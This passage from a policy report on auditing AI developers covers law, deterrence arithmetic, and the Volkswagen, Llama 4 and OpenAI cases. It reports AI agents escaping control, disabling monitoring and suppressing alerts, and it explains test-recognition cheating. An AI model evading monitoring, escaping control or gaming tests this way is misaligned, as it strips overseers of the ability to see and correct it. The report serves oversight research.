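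### The White House accord and federal law

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, it gives the auditor no legal right of access and sets no penalty of its own for lying.

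The accord might still have some legal effect through state law, because it could prompt signatories to make specific promises that a state can test. If a signatory falsely claimed that an outside auditor was checking its management of catastrophic risk, California could treat the claim as a false statement under SB 53.

The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal in Congress, so it gives auditors no powers yet. SB 53 would cease to apply if a federal law overrode state AI legislation. Illinois's act lets a developer comply with a designated federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires substantially equivalent or stricter independent audits.

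| Text | Who selects the auditor | What the auditor or authority may demand | Evidence beyond the company's control | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Whistleblowers; public incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 | No audit required | No audit powers | Whistleblowers; public incident reports | $1 million |
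| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | No audit powers | Public incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | Nothing; the AB 1405 report must disclose gaps in access | None | None for the company; auditors can lose their status |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | Information, model access and source code | The AI Office's own tests; whistleblowers; surprise inspections for some products | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
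| EU Code of Practice | The company | Adequate access for evaluators | Tests by other outside researchers | None of its own |
| White House accord | No binding rule | No legal right | None required by law | None of its own |

### What a penalty is worth when detection is unlikely

Suppose a company would gain an amount *G* from a lie. If the authorities discover and prove it, the company pays a fine *F* and suffers other losses *L*, such as lost customers. If the chance of discovery and proof is *p*, the lie costs more than it gains, on average, only when

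*p*(*F* + *L*) > *G*

A hypothetical company has revenue of $20 billion a year and would gain $20 million by hiding a test result and releasing a model on time. The table leaves out other losses for now.

| Maximum fine | Average cost if *p* is 5% | Average cost if *p* is 50% | Chance of discovery needed to outweigh the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (the three states, first violation) | $50,000 | $500,000 | Impossible: the fine is smaller than the gain |
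| $3 million (Illinois and New York, later violations) | $150,000 | $1.5 million | Impossible, for the same reason |
| $30 million (New York's original limit for later violations) | $1.5 million | $15 million | 67% |
| $600 million (3% of turnover in the EU) | $30 million | $300 million | 3.3% |

These are maximum fines, so actual fines might be lower. But if a company repeated a lie in 20 documents and an Illinois court counted each document as a separate violation, the combined limit would be $58 million. The act does not specify how to count violations.

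Other losses could easily matter more than a state fine. If exposure would also cost this company $400 million in lost business, a 5% chance of discovery would be about enough to make the lie unprofitable. Tripling the state fine to $3 million would lower that threshold only from 4.99% to 4.96%. But an audit that raised the chance of discovery from 3% to 10% would increase the average cost of the lie from $12 million to $40 million. For a large company, then, the Illinois audit may deter more through the embarrassment it could cause than through the fine, provided it has a real chance of finding the lie.

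The two approaches also reinforce each other. A specific answer to an auditor's question is easier for a prosecutor to prove false than a vague assurance, and a legal ban on false statements gives the employee who signs the answer a reason to check it. Neither does much to deter someone who is determined to lie and expects no one to find the evidence.

The calculation treats the company as a single decision-maker. A manager might earn a bonus from an early release while shareholders pay any fine, or might care far more about their own reputation than about the company's money. None of the three state laws fines managers personally for a false statement about catastrophic risk.

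### Enforcement so far

Illinois and New York have not enforced their acts because neither takes effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois's first compulsory audits come a year after that. California's auditor registry and verification organisations do not exist yet, and nobody can enforce the White House accord in court.

SB 53 was the only one of the three state bans in force during 2026. California has also sued OpenAI, and the next section covers that case in the record of companies' conduct.

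The European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission sent companies information requests that month. A request is an early step and doesn't imply that a company has done anything wrong. The Commission will be relying on the companies' honesty unless the AI Office checks their answers by evaluating the models itself.

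## Is deliberate deception likely enough to design for?

Checks that could expose a lying developer cost more than ordinary ones and intrude further on the company, so the case for them depends partly on how likely developers are to lie, which nobody has measured. The available cases differ greatly in strength as evidence. A carmaker was proven to have committed fraud, an AI developer acknowledged using a special model to win a high ranking, and another AI developer was sued over claims that no court has tested. Neither AI case is a proven deception of an auditor.

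### Proven deception: Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated on official emissions tests. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents.

Regulators took a good deal on trust in the official tests. To sell a model, a carmaker needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to Volkswagen's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, the company had to submit a signed application with results from published test procedures, and to describe and justify every device that could change how the emission controls worked. Equipo Nizkor's *Text of the Second Superseding Indictment charging six VW executives and employees*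 (2017) reproduces the charges, which were only accusations at that stage. The indictment alleges that regulators issued the certificates "based on the representations" of Volkswagen's staff. The law already banned "defeat devices", which weaken emission controls in normal driving, but regulators apparently relied on manufacturers to declare anything that might count as one.

In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers were designing an engine to meet a stricter American limit on nitrogen oxides. When those responsible realised that they could not meet the limit and still attract enough buyers, they decided to cheat. The test ran a car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds, so the engineers wrote software to recognise that sequence. According to regulators quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used clues such as steering wheel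 position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The car ran its full emission controls during a test but cut them back on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

The tests that exposed the difference were meant to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low emissions, not to find fraud, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, gave West Virginia University about $69,000 to test cars sold in America. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) used portable equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars, including two Volkswagens, on ordinary roads.

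In a California government laboratory, both Volkswagens passed, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre against a limit of 0.044. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

The researchers tested the cars in spring 2013 and presented their data in March 2014. Volkswagen then misled regulators for about a year and a half with test results and presentations that pointed to innocent technical problems, while regulators asked increasingly specific questions and ran their own tests. In 2014 Volkswagen's engineers improved the software's ability to recognise a test and installed the change in existing cars through an update that the company presented to regulators as a repair. Volkswagen engineers admitted the cheating on 3 September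 2015. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* dates the first affected sales to 2008, so the deception survived about seven years of official testing.

The road test worked because it provided a second source of evidence, as the public product does in the method Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose for AI. An outsider could buy or borrow a Volkswagen and drive it anywhere. Outsiders can't get the same access to a model that an AI developer uses only internally, so a deception about it might last longer.

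### Proven selection: Meta's Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and advertised its high score on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The score came from a different version than the one released. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

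Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its launch announcement, which Willison quotes, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", and the version's name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the leaderboard had no explicit rule against customised models. When questioned, Meta said that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions.

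The customisation seems to have made a large difference to the model's ranking. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the special version fell from second place to fifth when LMArena adjusted for length and formatting. According to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, the downloadable version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A social media post in the same article put it in 32nd place.

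This is close to what a selective developer does. Meta's statement about the score was true, but a reader could easily conclude that the downloadable model had earned it. It is unclear from the sources whether Meta intended that mistake. LMArena was also running a leaderboard, not an audit, and had apparently never asked Meta to confirm that the two versions were the same. It responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons, tightening its rules and testing the public version. The correction took only days, partly because anyone could obtain that version. A customer of the water-plant developer could not have checked a private version this way.

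### An untested allegation: California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by claiming to monitor its models robustly and test them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

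The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

OpenAI disputes this account. Scripps News quotes its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as saying the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He called the company's response to the attack extensive and transparent, and pointed to its published technical and independent reports. OpenAI had itself called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The Vanguard's *California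 AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested any of the allegations.

California could prove its case without proving deliberate deception. The complaint says OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. If employees missed the signs, the company may have believed its own assurances, and an auditor with access to the logs could have corrected them. It would be much closer to lying if managers saw the signs and kept giving the same assurances. The subpoena dispute is about withholding information rather than falsifying it, and OpenAI itself supplied the figure of 80 incidents. This is some evidence against a determined attempt to hide the problem, although the company was under investigation when it gave the figure.

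### Reasons to assume good faith

Most known failures at AI developers look more like carelessness than fraud. METR found weaknesses in the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI after both companies gave it access. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Brundage and colleagues attribute the shortcomings of internal testing mainly to companies' limited understanding of their own systems and to their incentives. They also point out that British and American government testers have found problems that developers then fixed before release. An auditor who mostly faces honest mistakes will probably do best by working closely with the company.

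But a competent deception also looks like carelessness. For a year and a half, Volkswagen encouraged regulators to think they were dealing with a technical fault. A list of apparent accidents at AI companies could therefore include a few deliberate deceptions, and there is no way to tell from the list how many.

Another argument is that a company cannot lie for long unless many employees stay silent. Suppose 30 people know about a deception and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret for seven years is 0.99²¹⁰, or about 12%. If only five people know, the chance is about 70%. On these invented numbers, a company could hide a deception much more easily if few employees knew about it.

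Volkswagen kept a large secret. The indictment alleges that some employees raised concerns as early as 2006 and that managers went ahead anyway. BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal* reports that a single employee eventually confirmed the cheating to the authorities, against supervisors' instructions. Staff later deleted thousands of documents after a series of meetings about what to do with their files, including one that 30 to 40 people attended. People in such a group do not decide independently, because they share managers and a fear of losing their jobs.

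One famous fraud can't show that employees usually stay silent, because a fraud that an employee stops in its first month rarely becomes famous. AI researchers may also be more willing to speak publicly than car engineers were. Three whom OpenAI dismissed have done so. But a developer that gives much of its work to AI agents may need fewer human accomplices.

Punishment and loss of reputation should discourage lying too. By January 2017, Volkswagen had agreed to US criminal and civil settlements worth about $20 billion, and prosecutors had charged six of its executives and employees. An AI company that depends on the trust of businesses and governments could lose more in sales than in fines.

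The threat of penalties did not stop Volkswagen, although the final bill of $20 billion was probably far larger than anyone there expected. Carder and colleagues note that the EPA had already sued the company in 1974 over defeat devices in four earlier models, and that it settled for $120,000. A penalty deters only people who think they may be caught, and the engineers had designed their software to avoid detection. The maximum fines in the American state laws on AI are also a tiny fraction of what Volkswagen paid.

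A more practical argument for trust is that suspicious auditors could lose access and get less frank answers. Most auditors work by invitation, and a company that feels accused may offer less access next time or have a lawyer attend every interview. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to involve active collaboration and to give the company a chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes. Managers have more reason to mention a fault if they expect the auditor to discuss it with them privately first.

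An auditor is less likely to offend developers if it applies the same checks to all of them. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency added screening for defeat devices to its compliance programmes within a week of accusing Volkswagen. A carmaker has little reason to take routine screening as an insult. Checks are harder to make routine when each AI developer negotiates its own terms, which is an argument for agreeing on terms across the industry or setting them by law.

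The last argument for the cooperative default is that auditors cannot yet perform the strongest alternative, AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues judged infeasible in January 2026. They also think a lower level may be appropriate where an auditor's mistake would do less harm. Requiring AAL-4 now would achieve nothing, and waiting for it could delay ordinary audits that would find real faults today.

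This is a good reason not to demand AAL-4, but it doesn't justify doing nothing about deception. The test that exposed Volkswagen needed a small grant, portable instruments and public roads, and it only had to withstand the trick that Volkswagen had used.

### Reasons to prepare for deceit

The reward for lying could grow as AI becomes more valuable. Brundage and colleagues write that developers have a conflict of interest because they compete on capability, speed and market position while deciding whether their own systems are safe enough to release. They warn that this can put pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early. They suggest higher assurance where companies have strong incentives to cut corners.

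Volkswagen made its decision under similar pressure. Its management saw selling diesel cars in America as an important strategic goal, and its engineers could not reach that goal honestly. An AI developer might face the same choice if a safety test threatened a release that its next round of funding depended on.

Higher stakes raise both what a company gains from lying and what it loses if caught. If both double, the chance of discovery needed to deter lying stays the same. Higher stakes therefore make lying more attractive only if the gain grows faster than the expected loss. That could easily happen in a race between companies, where the benefit of an early release is immediate and any punishment comes years later.

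A clean record is also weak evidence when few audits could have noticed a lie. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, and an audit at that level cannot detect any intentional concealment. To see how little such audits reveal, suppose there have been 20 of them, each of a different developer, and none has found a deception. Compare two possibilities, that each developer had a 10% chance of being deceptive or that none was:

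| Chance that an audit catches a deceptive developer | Chance of 20 clean audits if each developer had a 10% chance of being deceptive | Chance of 20 clean audits if none was deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 100% |
| 80% | 19% | 100% |

A reader who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should still give the first a 47% chance after 20 clean audits of the weaker kind, but about 16% after 20 of the stronger kind.

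Employees, customers, rival companies and journalists, as well as auditors, had opportunities to expose a lie, and outsiders questioned Meta's leaderboard entry almost immediately. This makes a clean record somewhat more reassuring for products that outsiders can use, but much less so for internal models and unpublished test results, where few people outside the company would know that anything was wrong.

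Some readers of an audit will not accept a conclusion that depends on trust, so the probability of deception hardly matters to them. Brundage and colleagues expect that a very sceptical party would refuse to rely even on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high. Two rival governments checking each other's AI companies would probably be in that position. Stronger checks could benefit an honest company here, because it would otherwise have no way to prove its honesty to a government that assumed it was deceptive.

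However, this argument covers only some audits. A hospital that buys a scheduling assistant does not need evidence that would satisfy a foreign intelligence service. Some governments do need such evidence, but the tools to produce it do not yet exist, so the argument supports research and trials more than an immediate requirement.

The best argument for preparing for deception is that many checks against lying also catch honest mistakes. Brundage and colleagues note that gaps in a company's compute accounts may result from an attempt to mislead auditors or from the company not fully understanding its own activities. An auditor benefits from finding the gap in either case.

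The same checks can expose false records made by a company's own AI systems. OpenAI has reported that agents it used internally were able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to Scripps News. A copy of the logs that neither the agents nor the staff could edit would protect against both this and a lying company.

Some checks help mainly when a developer is being deceptive. An unannounced visit stops a developer from using advance notice to hide things, and attacking tamper-proof hardware is an expensive way to test a company that never considered tampering. This is a reason to prefer independent logs, compute accounts and confirmation of model versions over methods that are useful only against deception.

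### How likely deception must be for a stronger audit to pay

An auditor does not need to know the exact probability of deception to decide whether to prepare for it. Suppose a stronger audit costs $4 million more than an ordinary one, which is plausible for a year at AAL-3 on the loose estimates of Brundage and colleagues. It raises the chance of catching a deception by 50 percentage points, and catching the deception averts a loss of $10 billion. These numbers are invented. The audit is worth its price when

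*p* × *d* × *a* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the developer is deceiving the auditor, *d* is the increase in the chance of catching it, *a* is the chance that catching it averts the loss, *L* is the loss and *C* is the extra cost. With *d* at 0.5 and *a* at 1, the stronger audit saves $5 billion on average for each deceptive developer. It pays once *p* exceeds $4 million ÷ $5 billion, which is 0.08%, or one developer in 1,250.

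That figure is low enough to make the stronger audit look clearly worthwhile, but it generously assumes that the method works as well as promised, and that every deception would cause the loss and catching it would always prevent the loss. The table shows results with both assumptions relaxed.

| Assumption | Increase in the chance of catching a deception | Chance that catching it averts the loss | Probability of deception above which the audit pays |
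|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 points | 100% | 0.08% |
| The method is much weaker | 10 points | 100% | 0.4% |
| Detection rarely averts the loss | 50 points | 10% | 0.8% |
| Both | 10 points | 10% | 4% |
| Detection very rarely averts the loss | 50 points | 1% | 8% |
| The method is weak and detection very rarely averts the loss | 10 points | 1% | 40% |
| The method fails completely | 0 points | Any | It never pays |

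The chance that detection averts the loss could be low. Most deceptions might conceal something embarrassing but harmless. The auditor might discover the lie only after criminals had stolen the model, or the company might release the model anyway. In Volkswagen's case, detection stopped further sales but could not undo years of pollution, and the company did not confess until a year and a half after the road data were presented.

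False accusations add another cost. Suppose the stronger audit wrongly accuses 2% of honest developers, and each accusation costs $500 million in delayed sales and legal fees. The average cost of auditing an honest developer rises by $10 million, and the threshold in the original example rises from 0.08% to about 0.28%. The auditor could also spend the $4 million on ordinary audits of other developers. If that would prevent $20 million of harm on average, the stronger audit is the better use only when *p* exceeds 0.4%.

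Catching honest mistakes, however, adds to the value of the stronger audit. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the developer has made a hidden error that would cause the same $10 billion loss, and the stronger audit raises the chance of catching and correcting it by 50 percentage points. That is worth $5 million on average, so the audit pays for itself even if no developer ever lies. The audit could also discourage some lies, a benefit that the formula leaves out.

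On these numbers, whether the stronger audit works often matters more than whether 1% or 3% of developers would lie. Defenders of the stronger audit should therefore measure *d*, for example in auditing games where the hiding team may forge records. The assumed loss needs similar scrutiny, because assuming a large enough loss can justify almost any precaution. Reducing the loss from $10 billion to $100 million raises the original threshold from 0.08% to 8%.

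The company and the public may also reach different answers from the same numbers. If the developer pays the $4 million but would bear only $100 million of the $10 billion loss, it has little financial reason to buy the stronger audit when *p* is 1%. The public would gain about $50 million from it on average. Governments, insurers or large customers therefore have a reason to require the stronger audit, or help pay for it, when most of the potential loss would fall on people outside the company.

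### Checks between trust and full suspicion

An audit can start from the cooperative assumption and still include checks that a dishonest developer would find hard to prepare for. Brundage and colleagues recommend several of these for the highest levels of assurance, but an auditor could use simple versions much sooner.

#### Random checks

Volkswagen could cheat because its engineers knew the test in advance. Carder and colleagues suggest "surprise" driving cycles, or cycles that regulators change periodically. An AI auditor could likewise write new tasks for each audit and run some of them through an ordinary customer's account. Brundage and colleagues want test environments where the company cannot watch or influence the tests, so that it cannot prepare the model for them.

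Random sampling works for records too. If a developer has falsified 1% of its test logs and the auditor can recognise a falsified log by examining it closely, checking a random sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling the logs will not reveal any that the developer deleted, so the auditor should draw part of the sample from a different list, such as the records of computing jobs, and ask for each job's test log.

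An auditing body could also choose at random which developers receive a stricter audit. If it picks one in ten each year, a developer that keeps up a deception for five years has a 41% chance of facing at least one stricter audit. If each stricter audit costs an extra $4 million, the average cost is $400,000 per developer per year. But random selection would usually miss a lie that lasts only a few weeks before a release.

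#### Short-notice inspections

A visit with a day's notice gives staff less time to remove files, move a model to another server or rehearse their answers. Such a visit is most useful when the auditor already knows what to ask for. An inspector who arrives at the water-plant developer with a list of computing jobs can request the corresponding transcripts that afternoon. Without a plan, the inspector may spend the day being shown around.

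According to the BBC, when an in-house lawyer at Volkswagen told staff that they would soon be formally required to preserve their documents, some employees took this as a signal and deleted them first. An auditor who suspects deception should therefore secure copies of the logs before telling the company what looks wrong. A contract can provide for this by requiring the developer to regularly send sealed copies of its logs to an outside custodian, who would open them only under agreed conditions.

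The developer has to agree to such inspections in advance, unless the law gives someone a right of entry. If developers agree at the start of every audit, rather than when an auditor asks later, the auditor can arrive at short notice without making an accusation.

#### Whistleblower channels

An employee can reveal what no sample would contain, such as the existence of a model missing from every list. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for employees and rewards for disclosures. Employees should be able to reach the auditor without first telling a manager. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research does not let staff outside an approved list do this, and the recent dismissals at the company may make others reluctant to try.

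An auditor has to treat a tip with care, since the employee may be mistaken or angry. If an engineer says that the water-plant developer built a special version for one customer, the auditor can look for that version's training run in the compute accounts. The auditor can include several unrelated runs in the same request to avoid identifying the engineer.

If a reporting channel receives no reports, that is only weak evidence that there is no wrongdoing. People at Volkswagen who knew about the emissions cheating kept it secret for years. Employees who stay silent may have nothing to report, or they may be afraid to speak up. Asking a random sample of staff in confidence whether they would use the channel would help to distinguish the two.

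#### Stricter audits after a trigger

The auditor can also begin with ordinary checks and agree in advance on what will trigger stricter ones. Some triggers depend on the stakes and apply even if the developer has done nothing suspicious. Brundage and colleagues propose a review after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and an auditor could add another trigger, the first sign that a model can help with attacks on infrastructure.

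The other kind depends on an inconsistency, such as a model that performs better for customers than it did in the audit, or computing use that the declared training runs do not explain. Suppose 10 of 1,000 developers are deceptive, and an inconsistency appears at 5 of them and at 50 of the 990 honest ones. At an extra $4 million each, stricter audits would cost $220 million for these 55 developers, compared with $4 billion for all 1,000. About 9% of the 55 would be deceptive. That share is high enough to justify the cost of a stricter audit even in the example where catching a deception averts the loss only one time in a hundred, provided the audit still raises the chance of detection by 50 percentage points.

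The other five deceptive developers would escape because their records were consistent. An auditing body should therefore also keep some random strict audits, so that a developer cannot avoid scrutiny just by keeping consistent records.

An inconsistency is also useful only if someone follows it up quickly. The difference between laboratory and road emissions was public from March 2014, but Volkswagen kept offering explanations and the regulators kept investigating them. An audit contract could give the developer, say, 30 days to explain an inconsistency with evidence the auditor can check. If the developer fails to do so, the auditor would automatically gain access to the raw logs and the right to test any version of the model.
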